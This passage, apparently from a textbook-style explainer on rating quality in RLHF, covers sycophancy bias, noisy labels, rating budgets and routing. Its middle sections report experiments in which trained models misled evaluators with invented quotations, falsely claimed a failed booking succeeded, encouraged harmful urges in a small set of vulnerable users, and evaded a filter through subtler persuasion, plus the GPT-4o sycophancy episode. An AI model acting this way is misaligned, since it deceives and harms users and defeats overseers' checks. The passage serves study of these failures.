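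The term 0.3 × 0.7 is large because the original assistant often gave both kinds of answer. If it had agreed with the user only 0.1% of the time, the same bias and the same β would have raised agreement to just 0.8%. A developer can therefore limit the damage by starting with an assistant that reliably gives the right answer.

With weak optimization, only the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers determine whether agreement rises or falls, but strong optimization can reverse the direction. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and 10% score 1. Agreeing answers are worse on average, and weak optimization (β = 1) lowers agreement from 30% to 26%. Strong optimization (β = 5) raises it to 86%, because the few overrated answers now make up most of the output. A longer training run could therefore cause harm that does not appear in a short one.

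Developers sometimes use the reward model without further training, by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on the order of the scores. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correction, an assistant that agrees in 30% of its answers will show the user an agreeing answer 94% of the time when it generates eight answers to choose from.

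To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. With best-of-N, sycophancy increased with the number of answers on these prompts and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. But instructions to agree or disagree may produce different answers from those an assistant would normally give, so the 30% to 40% is only a rough guide to ordinary use.

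### Where the bias comes from, and a penalty for agreement

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create this gap directly. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits raters' choices, the gap's direction depends on the average of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer in each pair. Near-unanimous choices weigh heavily in this average. Suppose 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% choose it in the tenth. The average is −0.09, which is negative, so corrections score slightly higher overall even though most raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine of the ten pairs.

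Raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. If they are right, it particularly affects thumbs buttons, follow-up messages and public voting sites, where users judge the answers to their own questions. A contractor who rates someone else's conversation may still share the user's mistake, but has less reason to defend it.

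They also propose a correction that leaves the ratings as they are and subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the original assistant's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among its corrections. In the salary example with biased ratings, λ is 0.4, which exactly cancels the gap, so agreement stays at 30%. With noisy but unbiased ratings, λ is 0 and training can go on reducing agreement. Of all the assistants that are no more sycophantic than the original, this penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

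The penalty stops sycophancy from getting worse, but it doesn't remove the 30% that was already there. The developer also needs to know which users are mistaken and needs a program to detect agreement. Implied agreement can be hard to detect, and an assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. It remains unclear whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

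### Experiments with corrupted ratings

Researchers can test the effect of noise by deliberately corrupting ratings. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels corrupted at random scored 80% on RewardBench, a standard test, and was still competitive with a model trained on clean data. With entirely random labels it scored 53%, about the same as guessing. Corrupted labels reduced accuracy more on reasoning and difficult conversations than on comparisons about safety, which the model still judged well.

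Simple arithmetic explains this resilience. If a share ε of raters' choices flip at random, the share who choose answer A changes from p to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\epsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

This is closer to an even split but stays on the same side as long as ε is below one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for people whose judgments vary. If the random part of a judgment follows the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit.

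A developer who knows the rate of random flips can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for DPO, the method that trains an assistant directly on comparisons. It replaces the usual penalty L for a recorded choice with

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(\text{choice as recorded}) - \epsilon\,L(\text{choice reversed})}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

In the opening example, the penalty was 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. With 20% of votes flipped, the corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. If the true choice is A, the developer records A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as with clean data. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the ratings then contain no information.

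The right value of ε is hard to know. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real data, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in the data for Anthropic's early assistant are noisy. That estimate is close to the 37% of cases in which Anthropic's workers disagreed with its researchers, but some of those disagreements may reflect taste rather than error.

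In practice, errors also cluster on certain comparisons. Suppose 20% of ratings are wrong overall, but the rate is 5% for the three quarters of pairs that are easy to check and 65% for the quarter that are hard. On the hard pairs, only 35% of raters choose the better answer, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse one. Applying the formula with ε = 0.2 makes this worse, because it estimates the true share as (0.35 − 0.2)/0.6 = 25%. An average error rate can therefore hide what is in effect a bias on difficult questions, and time pressure probably increases that bias.

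*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested training on ratings in which the chance of a flipped preference varied between comparisons. Accuracy fell sharply for every existing method tested as the flips increased. Ordinary DPO was among the most sensitive, while methods designed to resist noise did moderately better. The paper's own method did best. It estimates the probability of error for each comparison from features such as length. These estimates closely matched the true probabilities, but the researchers had generated the flips themselves, and human mistakes may follow less regular patterns.

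### Convincing evaluators who have little time

If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training may make an assistant more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about the long passages in *QuALITY* and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

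Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each argument, with access to the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

For the questions, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

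| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

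Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and argued for them more consistently than before. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Less effort doesn't explain the higher error rates. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). But no group of evaluators had unlimited time, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the deadline caused. Haste in the original ratings can't explain the task-specific result, because the people whose judgments trained that reward model had no time limit.

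A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on the explanation. It found that the reward models were never given the passages the questions were about, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The model in training was given only the start of each passage, and Chandna and colleagues estimate that this was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

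Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model that could read the full passages, which they gave to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer language model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passages therefore explains most of the gain, but the choice of language model also affected the original result. The researchers didn't repeat the other two experiments or the tests with human evaluators. In the programming tasks, the model saw incomplete descriptions of about a third of the problems, which may have caused some of the same trouble.

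*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team said that many companies also cut long texts during training, and that it had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters who lack time to check a long document. On that reading, the experiment represents an extreme case in which raters check nothing. It supports the claim that an assistant can learn to persuade when the reward doesn't depend on the facts, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training, where raters check some facts and the assistant has the information it needs.

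### Manipulating the few users who reward it

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. One of them, Micah Carroll, had earlier helped lead an experiment on such feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, simulated users talked to an assistant and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on those ratings, had users rate the new version, and repeated the process until ratings stopped improving.

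The assistant was a version of Llama that had already been through safety training. When all the users rewarded bad behavior, it learned that behavior within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Liang and colleagues addressed this same weakness by collecting ratings after the outcome. In another setting, users told the assistant about a harmful urge, such as a wish to use drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

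Not all users would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a population in which only 2% did. Background details in the conversation suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the assistant. After training, the assistant encouraged the harmful behavior of these users and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It did so even when the conversation didn't explicitly describe these users as gullible.

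The reweighting formula may explain why 2% can be enough, because it applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt gives no clue about the user, 98 sensible ratings outweigh 2 harmful ones. If the prompt reveals that the user is one of the 2%, the assistant can learn one behavior for her and another for everyone else, and the sensible ratings no longer counteract the harmful ones. Collecting more ratings from the same population wouldn't help. Paid raters are safer in this respect, because an assistant usually can't tell who will judge its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

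Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples of safe behavior into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior fell only slightly. The resulting assistants did better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on the tests would have underestimated the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, even assistants trained without the safety examples scored the same as the original assistant, probably because the test prompts didn't resemble those users' conversations.

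The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. They tried general and detailed instructions, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This earned the same good ratings and was harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports similar results in wider research on manipulation, where most training remedies have had mixed success and some may reward subtler deception.

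The same problem appeared in larger models, up to one with 27 billion parameters. But language models played all the users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The experiments show that the mechanism can work and that a small share of users is enough, but they don't measure how often real users reward harmful answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case in a real product. The company released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company worried about the effects on users' mental health and on people who relied on ChatGPT emotionally.

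The update combined several changes, including more recent data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

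A small change in the balance between rewards can reverse an assistant's behavior. Suppose the main signal scores answers that agree with a mistaken user 0.5 lower than answers that correct the user, while thumbs ratings score them 1 higher. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, agreeing answers score 0.2 lower overall. At 40%, they score 0.1 higher. With β = 10, an assistant that agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time before training would agree 5% of the time after training on the 20% mix and 54% after training on the 40% mix. OpenAI hasn't given the real weights in its account, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

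OpenAI's checks before the release gave mostly good results, including its automated tests and a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. But such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, the same bias can affect both the training and the trial, so a good trial result isn't independent evidence that the training worked.

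Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and its release checks didn't include a test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced some of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the rollback, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's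 use of ChatGPT changes over time.

These posts are good evidence of what OpenAI changed and when, but they don't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. The company called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI could test the explanation by training the same model with and without the thumbs reward, changing nothing else, and comparing how often each version endorses users' mistakes. Neither post reports such a test. The explanation fits the theory and the simulations, but so would one in which memory or another part of the update caused most of the problem.

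OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have been enough to stop the April update. The company planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and considered letting volunteers try some new versions before release. This could catch problems that a small trial misses, though volunteers are self-selected.

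## How to spend a fixed rating budget

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many quick ratings or fewer careful ones. Training tends to average out random errors in the ratings and magnify systematic ones, so the choice depends on which kind of error the money would remove.

### Several quick ratings or one slow one

In the earlier drift-diffusion example, a hasty rater is right 73% of the time and takes 0.92 minutes, while a careful one is right 88% of the time and takes 3.05. Three hasty raters take 2.8 minutes between them. If their errors are independent, their majority is right with probability

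$$0.73^3 + 3 \times 0.73^2 \times 0.27 = 82\%.$$

The careful rater takes 15 seconds longer than a hasty rater and is clearly more accurate. Five hasty raters together would match her accuracy, but they would take 4.6 minutes in total.

The developer wastes some rater time by paying for a third vote even when the first two agree. Skipping it in those cases leaves the verdict unchanged and cuts the average time to 2.2 minutes. The developer could also keep asking hasty raters until one answer is two votes ahead, which gives 88% accuracy in an average of 3.05 minutes. These figures match the careful rater's exactly because, in this model, each hasty vote moves the tally by one unit, and the careful rater keeps the same tally in her head until one answer is two units ahead.

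But every new rater has to read the answers first. The last column adds a minute of reading for each person.

| | Accuracy | Deciding time | Total time with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hasty raters, majority vote | 82% | 2.8 min | 5.8 min |
| Hasty raters until one answer leads by two | 88% | 3.05 min | 6.3 min |
| One careful rater | 88% | 3.05 min | 4.05 min |

One person with 5.8 minutes could read for a minute, think for almost five, and be right 94% of the time. The case for a single slow rating gets stronger as the answers get longer.

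A slow rater can also be more accurate than several hasty ones when raters share a bias, provided she uses the time to check something. Suppose one comparison in five is like the salary question, where first impressions are wrong and a hasty rater is right only 27% of the time. The majority vote of three hasty raters is then right on 69% of all comparisons, and adding more hasty raters can't raise that above 80%. A slow rater who only dwells on her first impression is right 73% of the time. If she does the calculation on the misleading fifth, she is right 88% of the time on those comparisons as well as the others.

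On questions of taste, the developer still needs several people to represent the range of opinion, which asking one person repeatedly can't do. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that relabeling by one expert can reduce errors about as well as consulting several. This assumes that errors are rare and independent, as slips of attention may be, but an expert who holds a mistaken belief will probably repeat the mistake.

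### New items once or old items again

So far the aim has been to get one comparison right. But a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, and money spent on rating one of them again can't be spent on a new one.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, worked out when repetition pays. For a fixed total number of ratings, their upper limit on the trained model's extra error is proportional to

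$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{1-2\beta_r},$$

where r is the number of ratings per item and β_r is the average probability that those ratings still leave on the wrong label. More ratings per item reduce β_r but raise √r, because the model sees fewer items. If raters are right 82.5% of the time, the expression is about 2.4 for one rating or three. Above that accuracy, rating each item once gives the better guarantee. At 73%, it comes to 4.7 for one rating and 3.8 for three, which favors repetition.

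That is a worst-case limit, and single ratings did better in experiments than it suggests. In one test on small photographs, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed among ten categories, so only 28% of labels were correct. Labeling each image once still produced the best model. Single labels also produced the best model in a test with real crowd labels from MS-COCO, a set of images of everyday objects, where the researchers fixed the budget at 35,000 annotations and varied the number per image from one to seven.

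These results depended on a method that gives less weight to labels from inaccurate workers. It trains a model on the raw labels, provisionally treats the model's predictions as correct, and estimates each worker's accuracy from how often their labels match those predictions. It then retrains the model with each worker's labels weighted by that accuracy. An older method estimates accuracy by comparing different workers' labels for the same image, which is impossible when each image has only one label. With the older method, results on the photographs improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. The newer method needs many labels from each worker, and on questions of taste it could give too little weight to careful workers whose preferences are in the minority.

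Single ratings also did better without any such correction. In *Clean or Annotate* (2021), Chen, Yu and Bowman used 12,000 annotations to label either 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times each. They tested three models of different sizes on four language tasks, including detecting offensive posts and answering questions about news stories. Labeling more items once gave better results than taking the majority vote of three labels in every case, by an average of 1.1 points for detecting offensive posts and 1.8 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

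Chen and colleagues also tested a compromise in which they bought single labels for 10,000 items, trained a model, and spent the remaining 2,000 annotations on two more labels for each of the 1,000 items that seemed most likely to be mislabeled. In the best version, these were the items whose recorded labels the model gave the lowest probability before it began to memorize mistakes. This version scored 0.1 points higher than single labeling on offensive posts and 0.4 higher on the sentence task. Repeated labeling does much less harm when it is confined to likely errors, but these gains are too small to show whether it is worthwhile.

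None of these tasks involved comparing an assistant's answers. The main reason to expect the same result there is that new answers cost almost nothing to generate. Repeated ratings make more sense when new items are scarce, or in a test set, where the developer needs the correct verdict on each item. Repeated ratings are also the only way to find out how much people disagree.

If a developer collects repeat ratings, it matters which item gets the next one. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) poses the problem with three items. One has two positive votes, one has a positive and a negative, and one has a single positive. If every level of support among raters was equally likely beforehand, one more vote on the split item raises the chance of identifying the majority view from 50% to 69%. One more vote on either of the others adds nothing on average,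 because a negative vote could at most produce a tie, which wouldn't change the best guess. But raters are probably almost evenly divided on an item that stays split after many votes, so paying for more votes on it would gain little.

### Correcting many cheap ratings with a few careful ones

A small number of careful ratings can measure a bias that cheap ratings share, which collecting more cheap ratings can't remove. Suppose 70% of 100,000 cheap ratings are positive. The developer picks another 500 answers at random and gets both a cheap and a careful rating of each. If 71% of the cheap ratings and 60% of the careful ones are positive, the cheap ratings run 11 points too high, and the corrected estimate for the original 70% is 59%.

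Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea for predictions from a machine-learning system, building on what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. Cheap human ratings can take the place of the predictions. Write f for a cheap rating and Y for a careful one, with N answers in the large set and n in the careful sample. The estimate and its variance are

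$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}.$$

The second term of the estimate is the correction. With 100,000 cheap ratings, σ²_f/N is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. This uncertainty is small if cheap and careful ratings usually agree.

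Suppose 60% of answers are satisfactory and the cheap ratings err equally often in both directions. Cheap and careful ratings then each have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If they agree on 85% of answers, the difference between them has a variance of 0.15. An estimate that combines 500 careful ratings with 100,000 cheap ones therefore has a variance of 0.15/500 + 0.24/100,000 = 0.000302. Dividing 0.24 by this variance gives 794, so the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 800 careful ratings alone. At 95% agreement, it is as precise as one from about 2,300.

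Below about 76% agreement, the correction varies more than the careful ratings, and the developer would do better to discard the cheap ones. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) avoids this problem by multiplying every cheap rating in the formula by a weight λ chosen from the data. The formula uses only the careful ratings when λ = 0 and gives the original estimate when λ = 1.

| Agreement between cheap and careful ratings | Worth in careful ratings, λ = 1 | Best λ | Worth in careful ratings, best λ |
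|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 440 | 0.44 | 620 |
| 85% | 790 | 0.68 | 940 |
| 95% | 2,300 | 0.89 | 2,500 |

The last column assumes that the developer knows the best weight, λ, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the careful sample, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the weighted estimate can be worse than the careful ratings alone if the two kinds of rating are too weakly correlated. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to be at least 1/√(n−2) to avoid this, where n is the number of careful ratings. The threshold is 0.04 with 500 careful ratings but 0.24 with 20, so when the careful sample is very small, even moderately good cheap ratings may not improve the estimate.

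Cheap ratings also cost something. The best ratio of careful answers to cheap ones is

$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{\sigma^2_f}\times\frac{\text{cost of a cheap rating}}{\text{cost of an answer in the careful sample}}}.$$

Suppose careful ratings cost $10 each, cheap ones cost 10 cents, and the budget is $5,000. The developer could buy only careful ratings and get 500. If the cheap ratings agree with the careful ones 85% of the time, it would do better to buy 440 careful ratings and about 5,600 cheap ratings of other items, which together are as informative as 625 careful ones. At 95% agreement, the best split is as informative as about 1,600 careful ratings. The quality of the cheap ratings therefore matters more here than their number. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the size of the careful sample, and warns that anyone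 who counts predictions as careful labels will collect too few careful labels.

All of this relies on choosing the careful sample at random. Suppose cheap ratings run 4 points too high for short answers and 20 points too high for long ones, and half of all answers are long. The right correction is 12 points. If careful raters work only on short answers because those are quicker to rate, the developer will subtract only 4 points. The corrected average will still be 8 points too high, and the margin of error will not reflect this. Unequal chances of selection are acceptable if the developer knows them and weights the sample to compensate. A related mistake is to train an AI judge on the same 500 careful ratings later used to measure its errors. The judge will do unusually well on those answers, so the correction will be too small.

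The method estimates averages, such as the share of answers that satisfy users, so it suits the surveys described earlier and the evaluation of models. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses it for evaluation. The method doesn't identify which individual ratings are wrong, and a reward model learns from them.

### Sending only some comparisons to people

For training, a developer can use routing, in which an AI judge rates most comparisons and people rate only those where human judgment is likely to help.

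*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a version from the research institute Ai2. The team collected ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4 for the more than 10,000 comparisons in MultiPref. They assembled many mixtures of the two, trained a reward model on each, and scored the model on RewardBench. They then used those scores to fit a formula that predicts how well a mixture will do. Its inputs are how many comparisons with certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar answers, are sent to people. With the formula, the team could assess many possible mixtures without training on them and pick the one with the best predicted score.

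On the MultiPref dataset, a mixture of human and AI ratings, about 37% of them human, beat human ratings alone. Miranda's team found similar patterns in three other datasets. Human ratings helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. The team suggests that simple prompts may not need a human rater, and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI.

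A developer who starts with no human ratings saves less than 63%, because fitting the formula required a dataset that people had rated in full. RewardBench was also used both to choose the mixture and to evaluate it, so the mixture may have less of an advantage elsewhere.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o rate every comparison, then trains a reward model on those ratings. For each comparison, the researchers subtract the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o rejected from its score for the answer GPT-4o chose. A large positive gap means that the rating fits the general pattern. A gap that is near zero or negative means that the rating fits poorly and is often wrong. The method automatically reverses the ratings with the most negative gaps and sends the comparisons with the next-lowest gaps to people.

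The next reward model trains on the human ratings, each counted four times, and on the AI ratings with large gaps. It leaves out much of the data in the middle, where the AI ratings are doubtful. The researchers repeated the cycle several times on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to rate all the data.

They tested the method on the data for Anthropic's early assistant, sending 6% of comparisons (roughly 9,700) to people, and on OpenAI's summarization data, sending 7% (roughly 6,500). Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% for the assistant data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% for the summaries. These gains were 15.9 and 5.3 times as large as when people rated the same number of comparisons chosen at random. The researchers also trained assistants with DPO on each set of ratings and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of an assistant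 that had no preference training.

| Source of the ratings | Win rate, assistant data | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human ratings | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human ratings (*RLTHF*) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human ratings throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right comparisons helped little without also giving human ratings extra weight and removing doubtful AI ones. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of targeted ratings raised accuracy on the assistant data from 75.0% to 87.7% with both of these steps, but only to 75.8% without them.

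The "human" ratings in these experiments were unusually clean, though. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human ratings, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the assistant data and 20% of the summary data. They did this because human errors tend to fall on the same hard comparisons that the method selects. The corrected ratings served as both the human answers and the standard of accuracy. A developer would face the same problem with human errors, because its raters would work on the hardest 6% of comparisons, with no human ratings of the other 94% to help correct their mistakes. The experiment shows what targeting can achieve with very accurate raters, which strengthens the case for giving the comparisons routed to humans to slow, careful raters.

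Routing can also miss a bias in the AI judge. If GPT-4o consistently favored long, warm answers, the reward model would learn that preference and give Answer B a large lead on the salary question, so the rating would look safe and no person would see it. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the most confident ratings, fewer than 0.1% of the data. That check should show if the judge has badly misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a narrower bias. A developer could set aside part of the budget for a random sample of all comparisons and apply the correction from the previous section. The routed comparisons can't serve as that sample, because the method picked them for being unusual.

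### Quantity, quality and choice of pairs

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (ICLR 2025), Sun, Shen and Ton tested the effects of the quantity and quality of comparisons in over 12,000 training runs. They used helpfulness and harmlessness data, with answers from six language models. An existing reward model served as the rater, and they made it err more often when two answers had similar scores. One set of runs used 40,000 comparisons and varied the error rate from 5% to 38%. Another kept the quality setting fixed and used 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 comparisons. They judged each new reward model by having it pick the best of 500 answers.

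Rating errors worsened results more under some training methods than others. The usual Bradley-Terry approach did best when fewer than 10% of ratings were wrong. With more errors, its results worsened more than those of a simpler method, which predicts from one answer at a time whether that answer won its comparison. The simpler method also improved more steadily as the number of comparisons grew. Raters of AI answers often disagree with researchers in a quarter of cases or more, so a developer buying cheap ratings may benefit from changing the training method as well as from buying better ratings.

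These runs don't show how a dollar spent on more ratings compares with a dollar spent on better ones, since that depends on prices. The simulated errors were also random, so the runs didn't test the effect of a bias that many raters share.

The choice of pairs also mattered, because two answers to the same prompt are often so alike that rating them provides little information. Sun and colleagues got better reward models by pairing answers to different prompts, and the gain was largest where answers to the same prompt were most similar. A simulated rater can score any two texts on one scale, but a person may have no good way to decide whether a correct salary calculation is better than a decent poem, and she has to read two prompts instead of one. Generating more varied answers to the same prompt would bring some of the benefit without requiring comparisons across prompts.

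### Counting seconds instead of ratings

A developer can also change the question so that each minute of a rater's time yields more information. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, choose the question that maximizes

$$R = \frac{\text{expected information from the answer, in bits}}{\text{expected time to answer, in seconds}}.$$

They tested this on teaching a program to tell positive words from negative ones. People could label a single word, pick the most positive or most negative of several and label it, or rank several and mark where the positive ones ended. The researchers timed people recruited on Prolific and, after attention checks, had data from 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. Picking from k words took about 4.0 + 0.63k seconds, and ranking them took about 4.4k seconds. The researchers then simulated answers from existing human scores and counted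 how many answers the program needed to reach 75% accuracy.

| Question | Seconds each | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick from four and label | 6.5 | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking needed 85% fewer questions than labeling, but with four words per question it took slightly longer overall than picking. Picking gave the most information per second with three words, while the rate for ranking was still rising at ten, the most the researchers considered. Choosing questions by information per second cut the total time by more than 57% compared with using labels alone.

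An assistant's answers take much longer to read than single words. If each answer takes a minute to read and deciding is quick, comparing two answers takes two minutes and yields at most one bit of information. Ranking four takes four minutes and yields at most 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. Ranking could therefore yield up to 2.3 times as much information per minute. The true figure would be lower, because raters have to keep four long answers in mind and may rely on length or layout to order the middle ones. A developer could time raters in a short pilot, as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did, but would also need careful judgments of some of the same answers to check whether accuracy had dropped.

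## Helping raters judge more carefully

Paying a rater to work slowly is worthwhile only if she spends the extra time checking something. A developer can direct that time by giving her a checklist, a list of claims to verify, or a model's criticisms of the answer, or by having several raters discuss a question before they vote.

According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), asking people whether they prefer A or B mostly produces quick, intuitive judgments, and asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument might produce better ones. With arguments, a rater who changes her mind when she sees a real flaw can judge answers she couldn't have assessed alone. But arguments can also amplify a rater's weaknesses, so one who welcomes any support for what she already believes may end up further from the truth.

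### Checklists, reasons and smaller claims

A checklist for the salary question might include working out what amount the 10% cut applies to. A rater who does this will choose Answer A. Checking whether the answer is warm and thorough instead would steer her towards Answer B.

The quality of the checklist mattered in *RubricBench* (2026), where two experienced evaluators compared 100 pairs of answers. They chose correctly 92% of the time with checklists written by people, but only 61% with checklists written by Gemini. Guessing would give 50%. The evaluators never worked without a checklist, so the test doesn't show how much the human checklists helped or whether Gemini's made their judgments worse.

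Somebody also has to write a good list, which takes little work per answer if the list serves thousands of answers, but a lot if every prompt needs its own. Using a list takes time too, and in *JudgmentBench* the annotators who used one were less accurate than those who compared answers without one.

Explaining a choice can take longer than making it, as it did for the evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE*, but it gives the developer written reasons to inspect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), about 20 general readers judged each pair of literary excerpts and explained their choices. The researchers used the explanations to look for people who were choosing at random, and excluded anyone whose text a detection tool identified as AI-written, though such tools can wrongly flag honest raters. They did not test whether writing explanations improves a person's judgment.

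Raters can miss one false statement among the many true ones in a long answer. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the whole answer will be correct only 36% of the time. A rater who checks each claim knows which ones she has verified, but 20 searches take far longer than forming an overall impression.

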